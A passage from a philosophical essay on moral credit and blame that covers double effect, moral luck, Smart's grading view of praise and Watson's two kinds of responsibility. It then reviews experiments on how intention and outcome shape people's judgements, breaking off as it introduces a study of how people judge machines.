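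Singh concludes that agents must act on the reasons that make the act right, and do so because they take those reasons to be strong enough to make it right. In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) approach the question through wrong acts, where our intuitions may be firmer because undeserved blame is unjust. They argue that an agent's attitudes to wrongness itself and to the features that make an act wrong can each affect how much blame the agent deserves, and that credit for right acts works the same way. Arpaly, in a later paper also called *Moral Worth*, replies that if one kind of concern gives an act moral worth, the other does not. Johnson King has since allowed for both. In a 2025 interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, she says that people are praiseworthy for what they care about and for what they try to do about it.

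The willing bystander passes all these tests if she also thought that helping was right, and the paid bystander fails them all. The accounts disagree about people like the traveller who runs for the AED on impulse. If he never considers whether he ought to help, Arpaly can give him full credit for the rescue, while Johnson King would praise him for caring about the man but not for acting rightly.

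### The two bombers

None of this shows that a motive can make an act wrong. The best-known principle that gives intention this power is the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. Aquinas, who is usually credited with the idea, argued that killing an attacker in self-defence can be lawful because the defender intends only to save his own life. His reason, as quoted in *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, was that moral acts "take their species according to what is intended", which means that a different intention makes a different kind of act.

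A traditional Catholic version, set out by Joseph Mangan in 1949, allows an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard example compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the blast will kill the same number of civilians. Supporters of the doctrine of double effect hold that only the tactical bomber may go ahead. If every civilian survived, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, while the tactical bomber's would have gone better than he expected.

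The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse every harm that an agent merely foresees. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she doesn't want the patient to die. Supporters can also accept some harms caused as a means, such as a surgeon's amputation of a limb to save a life. In some secular versions, intended harm is merely harder to justify than harm that is a side effect.

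It can be difficult to say exactly what someone intends. Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over, so he might claim that their actual deaths were a side effect. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids this problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something for his own purposes and harms them by doing so. The terror bomber does, even if he doesn't need them dead, whereas the tactical bomber has no use for them.

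Moral disapproval may also influence what people count as intended. Suppose a man swerves a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Some people would say that he intended the workman's death, but would not say this of someone who swerved the same trolley to save five people. In both cases the death is a by-product of changing tracks. If people call a death intended because they already think causing it was wrong, they can't use the intention as evidence that it was wrong.

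### The pilot who looks inward

McMahan (2009), an editor of *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, recalled that several young philosophers had submitted papers dismissing the doctrine in a footnote. Two of the doctrine's most influential critics were Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon.

In "Self-Defense" (1991), Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to answer that it depends on whether he intends to destroy the factory or to kill the children. The pilot needs to consider the factory, the hospital and the war rather than his own intentions. She also described Alfred, who wants his dying wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought it plainly permissible for him to give it to her. Alfred would deserve no thanks, like the swordsman who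 cured Seneca's tyrant, but nobody should stop him.

Alfred's case is more persuasive than the pilot's. A defender of double effect could sensibly tell the pilot that attacking the factory is permissible but setting out to kill the children is not. It is much harder to tell Alfred to withhold the cure until his motives improve.

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) tries to explain why double effect seems right to so many people. He argues that its supporters confuse using a principle to decide what to do with using it afterwards to assess how someone decided, a distinction he had already drawn in *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). For instance, when a man breaks a promise for selfish reasons, his act is normally wrong because he promised, while his selfishness is a fault in how he decided.

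Someone can act permissibly without deserving moral credit for it. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes a Mafioso who occasionally pays for his restaurant meal because he feels like showing off. By paying, he does all that he owes the owner, but he shows him no respect.

Scanlon explains the difference between the bombers by what their raids achieve. In war, people may use deadly force only for a military advantage such as destroying weapons, and frightening the population by killing some of it doesn't count as one. A raid on a factory can therefore have a justification that a raid on houses lacks. If the factory stands among the houses, even a pilot who hopes to kill civilians may be permitted to bomb it, provided the harm isn't excessive and this hope doesn't change where the bombs fall. Some defenders of the doctrine have moved in this direction.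 Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, discusses versions based on the intentions an agent could have had instead of the actual one.

Scanlon accepts that intention can matter to permissibility. A person's intentions help to predict what they will do next, so sending a malicious pilot may be dangerous. Intentions also matter when people rely on them. If a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health so that she will name him in her will, he wrongs her, but Scanlon traces this wrong to a more basic duty not to mislead people.

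### Humiliation and drowning

Lillehammer's counterexample is deliberate humiliation. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent competition turned away from your performance in disgust. It is true, and your friends would have found out eventually, but I say it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks my reason for saying it is part of what makes it wrong, and no deeper explanation is needed. Scanlon could answer that I took advantage of your vulnerability. But a friend who told the same story clumsily, meaning to make everyone laugh, might embarrass you just as much without deliberately humiliating you.

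Scanlon also argues that questions of permissibility apply only to things people can choose, and that people can't simply choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer replies that someone could regard two aims as equally reasonable and choose between them. In any case, even if I couldn't choose to have a kinder aim, I could have chosen not to act on this one by keeping quiet about the competition.

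Ralph Wedgwood offers a more general defence in "Defending Double Effect" (2011). He argues that the reason against bringing about something bad is normally stronger when the agent intends it than when it is a side effect, because agents are more fully involved, as agents, in what they intend. The terror bomber adjusts what he does so that civilians die, while the tactical bomber only fails to prevent their deaths. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* also bases the doctrine on the idea that people are more closely related to the effects they intend, and adds that actions form the agent as well as reveal him. Quinn appeals instead to how the victims are treated, arguing that a person who harms people as a means presumes that they are available for his purposes.

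These arguments make it plausible that intention sometimes counts against an act, but they don't show that it usually decides whether the act is permissible. Alfred is fully involved, as an agent, in trying to kill his wife, yet it is still permissible for him to give her the medicine.

Mill faced a similar challenge to his claim that rescuing a drowning person is right whatever the rescuer's motive. A clergyman, J. Llewelyn Davies, asked whether it would be morally right for a tyrant to save an enemy who had jumped into the sea to escape, if the tyrant's purpose was to torture him. In a note to the 1864 edition of *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that this rescuer differs from a benevolent one in more than motive. "The act itself is different", he wrote, because the rescue is only the first step in something far worse than leaving the man to drown.

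Mill's reply relies on his distinction between intention and motive. The tyrant intends torture as well as rescue. The paid bystander intends to collect money, which does the stranger no harm, so Mill can still call his rescue right.

But the tyrant, who plans to save his enemy from drowning and then torture him, could stop after the rescue. Someone watching from the beach might well tell him to pull the man out and then let him go. Suppose the tyrant dies as soon as they reach the shore, and his enemy walks away. Thomson could say that the rescue was permissible and that the tyrant was a monster for carrying it out in order to torture the man. Mill would call the rescue the beginning of an atrocity. Both descriptions seem accurate, and neither implies that the tyrant is owed gratitude.

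### Luck and results

If credit and blame depend only on what people intended, results they couldn't control should make no difference to either. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams challenged this in two papers, both called "Moral Luck" (1976). Nagel's example is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself, and others will blame him, far more than if the road had been empty, though his negligence is the same either way. Nagel thought we can't easily give up either the practice of judging people by results or the principle that they aren't to blame for what they can't control.

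He also thought luck affects the situations people face and the temperaments they bring to them, as well as the results of their actions. Someone who became a Nazi officer might have led a harmless life if he had left Germany before the war. If we discount everything that depends on luck, there may be nothing left to judge.

Williams described a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily and felt only what a spectator feels. Williams called the special kind of regret we expect the driver to feel "agent-regret". Agent-regret shows that people's relation to what they have done isn't limited to what they intended, but not that this driver deserves blame.

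One reply to Nagel is that results are evidence of carelessness. A crash leads people to check the brakes, which nobody would otherwise have looked at. This explains some of the extra blame the unlucky driver receives, but not why it persists when we know that a lucky driver was equally careless. Michael Zimmerman has a better answer. He argues that the unlucky driver is responsible for a death as well as his negligence, but is no more to blame than the lucky driver, who is responsible only for negligence.

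The same answer works for the willing bystander, whom we can praise for saving the stranger if the stranger survives and only for trying otherwise. Johnson King would give results a little more weight. She thinks people can earn "extra credit" when they deliberately bring about good things by acting on what they rightly care about, though she traces even this credit to the agent's good will.

Nagel's driver also shows that blame doesn't require an intention to harm. As Tal and Tierney remark, it is no accident that someone who knowingly drives with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Killing someone through carelessness can be a serious wrong, but moral credit has no obvious equivalent, since nobody earns praise for saving a life that way.

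### The rewarded rescuer and the accidental one

If Thomson is right that an agent's intention never makes an act wrong, the paid bystander was allowed to use the AED, and anyone who had known his motive should still have let him through. The traveller's family can also approve of the airport's reward scheme, which led an indifferent man to save a life. They would be approving of the scheme's fitness, and the paid bystander's part in the scheme is much like the AED's.

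Yet none of this settles what the rescuer deserves. Foot's criticism that he didn't treat a man's dying as a reason to act applies to him but not to the AED. Thomson's view doesn't rebut that criticism, because the criticism is about the rescuer and not about whether he was allowed to help.

The passenger who knocked the switch doesn't deserve the criticism or the credit. He was allowed to swing his bag off his shoulder whether or not there was an AED behind him. To judge whether he is admirable, the family would need to know what he would have done if he had seen the stranger fall.

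## The case for judging people as we judge things

An engineer judges an untested AED by asking what it would do if somebody's heart stopped. The family wants to know much the same thing about the passenger, how he would have performed. J. J. C. Smart thought that clear-headed people would judge one another only in this way, as better or worse specimens, and would give up the ordinary idea that anyone is to blame.

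### Grading apples, faces and people

In "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961), Smart distinguished praise as the opposite of blame from praise as the opposite of what he called "dispraise". To praise something in the second sense is simply to grade it favourably. Someone can praise an apple for its flavour or a face for its beauty without supposing that either is responsible for being good. Smart thought people could grade one another's courage and honesty in the same way.

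Blaming someone involves more than giving them a low grade. *On an Apparent Asymmetry in Attitude Desert* (Alm 2007) explains that, on Smart's view, people blame only persons, and usually imply a kind of responsibility that conflicts with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, Smart compared the ordinary idea of wickedness to a yellow stain on the soul. People who call a man wicked would laugh if asked what colour souls are, but they feel an abhorrence for him that they would never feel for a typhoon or an octopus. Smart thought that nothing in the man justified the difference.

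His case depends on an argument about free will, which Smart (1984) restated at length in *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth*. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

1. Either earlier states of the world determine what a person does, or pure chance plays some part in it.
2. If earlier states determine it, the person could not have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances.
3. To the extent that it is chance, the action doesn't come from the person's character, beliefs or desires, so it is no more to their discredit than an accident.
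4. Ordinary blame assumes that the person could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances, and not by chance.
5. So ordinary blame assumes something that is never true.
6. Grading makes no such assumption. A sour apple is no less sour because a cold summer made it so.
7. So a clear-headed person can go on grading people but should stop blaming them in the ordinary sense.

Smart illustrated the third step with someone whose actions happened by chance, and who might find himself, to his horror, eating a toad. Few people would call that freedom. The philosopher C. A. Campbell had proposed "contra-causal freedom" as an alternative to both determinism and chance. He thought we exercise it when we do our duty against our strongest desire, and that we can discover it by introspection. Smart replied that when we look inward, we find ourselves thinking "I can do this and I can do that",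 which a determinist can also accept.

The fourth step is much easier to dispute. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who is deciding whether to do something. Another man, Black, wants him to do it and would interfere with his thinking if he showed any sign of refusing. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Critics ask how Black could know in advance what Jones would do unless something had already determined it. If something had, anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. Even so, the example makes it hard to treat the fourth step as obvious, and Strawson would have rejected it too.

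Smart kept a weaker sense of "could have done otherwise". If he drops a china plate and it survives, he can say that it could have broken, because a slightly different fall would have broken it, but he can't say this of an aluminium plate. An ordinary thief could have done otherwise, since he would have held back if he had been certain of being caught, whereas a kleptomaniac would have stolen anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, when Smart called someone responsible, he meant only that they would have refrained if they had had a motive to. Blaming them then means dispraising them and judging that they were responsible in this sense. So Smart was proposing to replace ordinary blame with something more modest, though anyone who thinks ordinary blame was always this modest has no need to replace it.

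### One standard for everything

Some philosophers reach a similar position without relying on determinism. Act consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Global consequentialists apply the same test to everything else. In "Global Consequentialism" (2000), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith extended it to motives, rules and characters, and even to climates and eye colour. Julia Driver argued in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001) that a character trait is a moral virtue if it systematically produces good, whatever the person who has it knows or intends.

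The idea is much older than its name. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) quotes Jeremy Bentham's view that, strictly speaking, only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, and other things are good or bad only on account of them. Adams also noticed that Bentham didn't keep to this view. Bentham judged a motive by the intention it gave rise to, and the intention by the consequences the agent expected, when he ought to have judged both by their actual effects.

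On the global view, the airport's AED, its reward scheme and the willing bystander's kindness are all good because people live who would otherwise die. A mild winter that puts less strain on people's hearts is good for the same reason. Ord claims in *How to be a consequentialist about everything* that global consequentialism is simpler and more expressive than the version restricted to acts. It does allow finer distinctions. Smart imagined a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 who jumps into a river to save someone from drowning and finds that he has rescued Hitler. The act was wrong because its results were terrible, but the motive was good because the desire to save lives usually leads people to do good.

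One can consistently approve of a motive and condemn the act it produces, though critics deny this. The two verdicts concern different questions, just as a good recipe can produce a bad cake when the eggs are off. In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends the view against the charge of inconsistency, but would apply the test only to things that can properly be right or wrong, such as acts, decision procedures, motives and public moral codes.

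That limit avoids the odd result that a climate could be morally wrong, but it brings back the original question. A global consequentialist who accepts the limit has to explain why motives belong on the list and defibrillators don't. Consequences alone can't explain this, because both have them. One who rejects the limit has to explain why people thank the bystander but not the mild winter, if both are good in the same way.

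### The usefulness of praise

Henry Sidgwick's consequentialist answer, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), was that utilitarians should give praise mainly according to how much good the praise will do, and only secondarily according to how useful the praised quality is. Praising somebody is an action with its own effects, which can differ widely from the effects of what we are praising.

Smart used this distinction constantly in *Utilitarianism for and against*. He argued that self-love is useful in moderation, but most people already have too much of it, so praising it would be a mistake. The man who saved Hitler from drowning should perhaps get a medal, to encourage others to make similar rescues. Smart also imagined sailors who capture an enemy submarine commander. His skill and courage have done nothing but harm, yet the sailors are right to honour him, because doing so encourages the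 same qualities on their own side.

The same goes for blame. In the nursery rhyme, a kingdom is lost for want of a horseshoe nail, and the philosopher A. N. Prior objected that consequentialists would have to hold the blacksmith responsible for all of it. Smart replied that we should ask "Whom would it be useful to blame?" Blaming the blacksmith for the loss of the kingdom might only make him neurotic, and then he would shoe even more horses badly. It would be more useful to blame a general who lost the battle by getting drunk.

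This gives the consequentialist a good reply to Adam Smith's remark about the chest of drawers. We may *approve* of both the man and the furniture because they are useful, but we have a further reason to *praise* the man, since praise may lead him and others like him to behave better, while it cannot improve furniture.

The reply also explains why people feel that blame requires control. Alm discusses a scene in *Taxi Driver* in which a young cabbie tells an older one, Wizard, that his remark is about the dumbest thing the young man has ever heard. Wizard asks whether he was expecting Bertrand Russell. Alm points out that Wizard is objecting to the criticism without denying that the remark was stupid, because there is normally no point in criticising people who couldn't have done better. If that is right, control matters much more to whether we should voice a low opinion of someone than to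 whether the opinion is true.

### The dead, the silent admirer and the trainable device

Consequentialists say we praise people because people respond to praise. They should therefore have trouble accounting for praise for those who can't respond to it, and for things that can respond but aren't people.

Suppose the willing bystander dies, and a speaker at her funeral describes the rescue. The speech can't lead her to save anyone else, but it might lead the mourners to do so. Smart wrote in 1961 that to praise a class of actions is "to encourage people to do actions of that class", and on that view it doesn't matter whether the person being praised is alive. Commending a chest of drawers in front of an apprentice carpenter also has good effects, but they come from the apprentice's wish to make good furniture, since other chests of drawers can't try to resemble the one praised. So the consequentialist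 can account for praise of the dead, although most speakers at funerals would deny that they spoke in order to influence the mourners' conduct.

Private admiration is harder for the consequentialist to explain. A passenger sees the rescue from across the hall, thinks how good the woman is, and boards his flight without ever mentioning it. In *Praise*, Telech objects that theories like Smart's make praise essentially public, although we can praise someone privately, just as we can blame someone in our hearts. The consequentialist might answer that the passenger's admiration will make him more likely to help someone himself. But if he dies on the flight, his admiration was no less fitting, even though it had no good effects.

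Smart could say that the passenger was only grading her. That would explain his good opinion of her, but grading needn't involve admiration. Telech imagines Satan judging correctly that a woman has done the right thing for the right reasons, but thinking her a sucker. Satan grades her correctly but lacks the passenger's favourable attitude, and the usefulness of that attitude doesn't show that she merits it. McElwee (2019) argues more generally in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* that consequences are good evidence of what we have reason to do, but that some moral concepts concern what there is reason to feel.

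Smart's own examples add to the difficulty. He thought a utilitarian might have to hide his approval of an action, or praise one he didn't approve of. That makes sense only if approving is different from praising, so the usefulness of praise can't explain the approval. Of the three cases, I would count only this one as a failure, if the consequentialist wanted to explain moral approval and not just the habit of expressing it.

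Suppose the airport buys a device that learns. After each rescue, the staff press a green button if the device did well, and its software makes it more likely to do the same next time. Within a year it gives much clearer instructions. The German philosopher Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where a motive can usefully be applied. By that standard, the staff seem to be applying a motive to the device.

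A consequentialist can coherently accept this and call pressing the button praise, and people already praise dogs for sitting. But the theory then explains a different distinction, between things that rewards can change and things that they can't, and the learning device falls on the same side as the bystander. Praise in this sense doesn't require the staff who press the button to think well of the device.

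A consequentialist could instead insist that only a being with motives can respond to praise, as opposed to mere reward. Telech cites psychological research in which specific praise, unlike rewards, increased people's motivation to pursue an activity for its own sake. This difference is real and may distinguish thanking a person from pressing a button. But a consequentialist who relies on it has admitted that how the thing responds matters, not just whether it improves.

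If we praise people according to how easily they can be influenced, we also favour the wrong bystander. The paid one is very easy to influence, while the willing one would have helped without praise, so praising her would seem pointless. In 1984 Smart suggested that the test of diminished responsibility might be an inability to be influenced by threats or by reasonable argument. By that test, a woman whom no threat could stop from saving a life looks uncomfortably like his kleptomaniac. Smart could answer that she would have stopped at once if shown that the man was only asleep. That is a good answer, but it credits her with responding to reasons, which is much more than responding to incentives.

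### Watson's two kinds of responsibility

The American philosopher Gary Watson offered a way to keep what is right in Smart's view without treating people like apples. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), he distinguished attributability from accountability. As Levy explains it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to someone if it expresses who they are and where they stand on questions of value. They are accountable for it if it would be fair to sanction or benefit them because of it.

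Watson took an example from Peter van Inwagen, who knew a philosopher with a paper denying that anyone is morally responsible. When somebody stole the philosopher's books, he called the theft shoddy. Van Inwagen thought the philosopher had contradicted himself. Watson disagreed, because calling the theft shoddy is a judgement of what the thief showed himself to be, and doesn't imply that it would be fair to make him suffer for it.

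In everyday cases, too, a fault can be attributable to someone without his being accountable to others for it. Someone who takes a dull, safe job over a risky one he would have loved may have been timid, and his friends may think a little less of him for it, but they have no right to punish him. Accountability requires more than attributability because sanctions are burdens, and it seems unfair to impose them on people who had no reasonable chance to avoid them. A man brought up by thieves may be callous, and the callousness may be his own, even if punishing him would be unfair because he had too little chance to become anything else.

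This suggests a middle position between grading and desert. Judging that the paid bystander is callous is more than grading him, because it concerns what he thinks is worth doing, whereas a sour apple has no view about that. He can also answer the judgement, as an apple can't. If he explains that he had frozen in terror and that the thought of the reward got him moving, his critics may have to withdraw the judgement. But in judging him callous they haven't yet said that he deserves to suffer or that anyone may reproach him.

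Smart might reply that this is still grading, on a scale for ends instead of flavour. In one sense he would be right, since both judgements rank their objects as better or worse. But the scale for ends applies only to beings that have ends, and on Watson's view the judgement is of the person "as an adopter of ends". If Smart grants this, he accepts a difference between the bystander and the AED that doesn't depend on whether saying so is useful. That difference also explains the silent passenger's admiration, which was a response to what the rescue showed about the bystander.

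The middle position works better for praise than for blame. In *Worthy of Praise* (2014), Andrew Eshleman argues that praiseworthiness does not mirror blameworthiness in the accountability sense, and that esteem and gratitude make more sense as responses to what an agent's actions reveal. The two bystanders fit this account. Under the airport's scheme, the paid bystander is entitled to his money, and the airport would wrong him by withholding it, but that doesn't entitle him to anyone's esteem. The willing bystander has earned esteem even if she never claims the money.

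Levy objects that someone can be bad without being blameworthy, and prefers to tie responsibility to choice. A defender of Watson can agree that blame in the full sense needs more than a disclosed fault. Attributability would still allow moral judgements of persons even if nobody were ever blameworthy in that sense.

### What free-will sceptics keep

Derk Pereboom thinks people lack the kind of free will needed for what he calls basic desert. In this sense of desert, a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, apart from any good that blaming him might do. Pereboom supports his view partly with cases in which one person manipulates another's reasoning. Unlike Smart, he doesn't treat what remains of praise and blame as a matter of grades and incentives.

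Derk Pereboom still holds that some acts are right and others wrong, and he keeps much of the practice of blaming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would justify blame as a way to protect potential victims, bring about reconciliation and help form the wrongdoer's moral character. He argues that society may detain a dangerous criminal for the same sort of reason that it may quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, even though the infected person has done nothing to deserve it. Society must then treat the criminal as well as it would treat the patient, a standard most prisons don't meet.

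Protection alone would put people and things in the same category, because manufacturers also recall faulty AEDs to protect people. Reconciliation and moral formation don't apply to an AED. Nobody can reconcile with a device, because there was never a relationship to damage. Moral formation, as Pereboom understands it, means getting a person to see for himself that he acted badly and to want to change. A technician who corrects a device's settings doesn't do this, even if the device then works perfectly.

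R. Jay Wallace complained that accounts like Smart's leave out the attitudes involved in blame, which respond to what a particular person has done. Pereboom's view is less open to this complaint because he would replace resentment with attitudes such as disappointment and sorrow, which are also about the person and what he did. Whether these attitudes are enough is partly a question of temperament, and someone betrayed by a friend may find sadness insufficient.

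Gratitude has to change as well, because if nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, nobody deserves credit in that sense either, including the woman who ran for the AED. Pereboom thinks we could still be thankful to people like her and take joy in what they have done. The saved traveller could accept all this and still truthfully tell her that what she did was good and showed how much a stranger's life mattered to her.

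## Experiments on how people judge persons and machines

Philosophers who compare the willing and the paid bystander often appeal to what most people would think of each. Psychologists can test these claims by changing one detail of a story at a time, such as what a character believed. In these experiments, how much people blame a character depends heavily on the character's state of mind. Praise is harder to predict, and studies of how people judge machines have produced conflicting results.

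### Blame, praise and what the agent believed

*Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) reports two matching online experiments. In one, 623 people read six stories about a character who might harm somebody. The versions varied in whether the character expected the harm and whether it happened. The readers rated how intentional the action was, how much harm it did and how much blame the character deserved. In the other, 628 people read six stories about helping and rated praise instead of blame.

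The researchers then measured how strongly the ratings of intention and outcome predicted the ratings of blame and praise. They used standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations a moral rating changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays fixed. Blame depended far more on intention (0.70) than on outcome (0.26), while praise depended slightly more on outcome (0.51) than on intention (0.44).

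The difference between how well intention and outcome predicted praise was small and varied from story to story. In a story about a necklace, they predicted praise equally well, at 0.48 each, but in one about a hospital the figures were 0.39 for intention and 0.55 for outcome. The difference for blame was large in all six stories.

"Intention" also had a narrow meaning in these experiments, because the stories varied it mainly through what the character believed. In a harmful story, Sun Yao sprays insecticide, believing either that her neighbour is out or that he is at home and will breathe it in. In a helpful one, Zhou Yan warns a skier about rubbish on the slope, believing either that he is a beginner in danger or that he is a professional who can easily avoid it. Neither belief makes Zhou Yan greedy or uncaring. The helpful story compares someone who thinks help is needed with someone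 who doesn't. The two bystanders don't differ in this way, because both know that the stranger may die.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, found that intention affected praise more than outcome did. They asked 28 students in Beijing to rate, from 1 to 7, how much praise people deserved in stories where a life might be at stake. A helpful intention raised the average rating from 3.31 to 5.27, and a good outcome raised it from 3.57 to 5.01. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen their 40 stories from a longer list partly because readers in a pilot study rated the versions differently. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that people generally give outcomes more weight than intentions when they praise.

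The pilot ratings also roughly measure Adam Smith's "shadow of merit". People who tried to help and succeeded scored 6.35, those who tried and failed scored 5.23, and those who helped by accident scored 3.77, about a point more than people who neither meant to help nor did. If readers treated the airport cases similarly, they would give the passenger who knocked the switch some praise, but less than they would give a bystander who did everything right but whose patient died.

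In a second study, Li and colleagues asked some readers to imagine being the victim. Onlookers' blame still depended more on intention (coefficient 0.62) than on outcome (0.35), but the blame of readers who imagined being the victim depended more on outcome (0.52) than on intention (0.40). Praise depended more on outcome from both points of view. A third study included more severe harm. In a story about a man who takes his colleagues to eat sushi, the coefficient for intention in onlookers' blame was 0.61 when the colleagues got diarrhoea and 0.35 when they got a life-threatening infection.

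### Belief, desire and wrongness

Believing that an action will cause harm is different from wanting it to. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) varied the two separately. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Versions of the story differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether her partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Some participants rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was, and others rated how much blame she deserved.

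| Share of the variation in ratings | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent believed | 62% | 50% |
| What the agent wanted | 21% | 13% |
| What happened | 3% | 22% |

Belief mattered most to both judgements. Cushman found this intuitive. Someone who feeds a guest a cake they believe is poisonous has done wrong even if they don't want to hurt the guest, but someone who merely hopes the cake is poisonous, without believing at all that it is, has not.

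The outcome mattered much more to blame than to wrongness, while state of mind mattered more to wrongness. If ordinary judgement followed the philosophical view that bad intentions reduce an agent's credit without making the act wrong, we would expect state of mind to matter more to blame. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought Alfred was plainly permitted to give his wife the cure that he believed was poison. Cushman's participants rated failed attempts to harm as seriously wrong, so they would probably have condemned him.

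In a further experiment Cushman asked about permissibility and punishment, and judgments of permissibility also depended mainly on state of mind. This is evidence against the suggestion that participants took "How wrong was Jenny's behaviour?" as a question about her character. T. M. Scanlon could still reply that they were assessing, after the event, how Jenny had decided, rather than advising her on what she may do. The experiment can't exclude this, because participants who confused these two questions in the way Scanlon describes would give the same ratings.

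Cushman proposed that two mental processes produce these judgements. In one, people start from an action and examine the state of mind behind it. In the other, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. This would explain why people give a little blame to someone who causes harm by accident, even though they don't think the person acted wrongly. It would also explain why people blame a failed attacker less if the victim comes to the same harm in some other way than if the victim escapes unharmed. In the first case, people would look for the cause of the harm and find that it wasn't the attacker.

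### The chairman who didn't care

The American philosopher Joshua Knobe ran the best-known experiment on praise and blame. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In the second, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little.

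In both versions, the chairman merely foresaw the side effect. But 82% of the people who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got much the same result when he repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who orders his men up a hill, either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it, without caring what happens to them. Across the two experiments, people gave the indifferent character 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

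At first this seems to conflict with the finding that praise depends heavily on outcomes. The outcome was good and the chairman knew it would be, so he should have received plenty of praise if those were what earned it.

The conflict largely disappears because the stories differ in what they reveal about motive. Zhou Yan, who warns the skier, never says that she doesn't care about him, so readers can assume that she means well even when she thinks he is in no danger. They can't assume this about the chairman. Together, the experiments suggest that people are fairly ready to praise someone who did good without knowing how much good they were doing, but not someone who knew and didn't care.

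In a recent review, *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude that praise usually depends less on intent than blame does. For example, people blame an agent much less for a bad outcome if the agent couldn't control it, but they don't reduce their praise in the same way for a good outcome the agent couldn't control. Motives still affect praise, though, as people think an action more praiseworthy if it comes from a real desire to help than if the agent had a selfish reason or was under pressure.

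Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people take less care over praise than blame because mistaken praise usually just pleases the person who receives it, whereas mistaken blame harms an innocent person and may provoke retaliation. This may explain why people are generous to accidental helpers, but not why they are so reluctant to praise the chairman, since mistakenly praising him would do little harm too.

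A better explanation is that the chairman has the same fault in both stories. He ignored the harm to the environment, which was a reason against the programme, and the benefit, which was a reason in favour. Indifference is enough to make someone blameworthy for a harm they knowingly cause, but it can't make anyone praiseworthy for a benefit. This is close to Philippa Foot's criticism of the paid bystander. *Explaining the Knobe effect* similarly argues that the results look asymmetrical only if we treat praise and blame as instances of a single concept, moral responsibility.

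Participants in such an experiment should give the paid bystander somewhat more moral credit than the chairman, because saving the man is part of the bystander's plan rather than a side effect. But if these findings are a guide, they should give him clearly less credit than the woman who acts for the stranger's sake.

Ordinary people, as well as philosophers, judge someone's character separately from what they have done, and may think worse of the character. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study of two chief executives, one who asks for a cash bonus and one who asks for a marble table engraved with his own likeness. Participants thought the second had a worse character, though they didn't think either request was wrong.

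Knobe thought that disapproval might explain why people called the harm intentional. If so, the figure of 0.70 for blame is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues used readers' own ratings of intention to predict their blame. Some readers may have rated an act as more intentional because they already blamed the character. This can't account for the whole relationship, since the researchers randomly chose which readers learned that the character expected harm.

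### A formula for people and a formula for machines

Researchers can use the same methods to study judgments of machines by changing who performs the action. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) reported the largest early study of this kind, with nearly 6,000 people in the United States. They described dozens of events, such as an excavator digging up a grave by accident or an employer discriminating against job applicants. Some participants read that a person had performed the action, and others that a machine had.

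The researchers summarised more than 27,000 responses with a simple formula:

W = B1·H + B2·I + B3·H·I

H is how harmful people thought the action was, and I is how intentional they thought it was, both on a scale from 0 to 1. W is wrongness, where 0 means extremely right, 0.5 neither right nor wrong, and 1 extremely wrong. The B terms are weights the researchers estimated from the data, and B3 shows how much harm and intention reinforce each other. The full model has further terms, but they cancel out when we compare two actions that differ only in harm or intention.

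| | B1 (harm) | B2 (intention) | B3 (harm × intention) |
|---|---|---|---|
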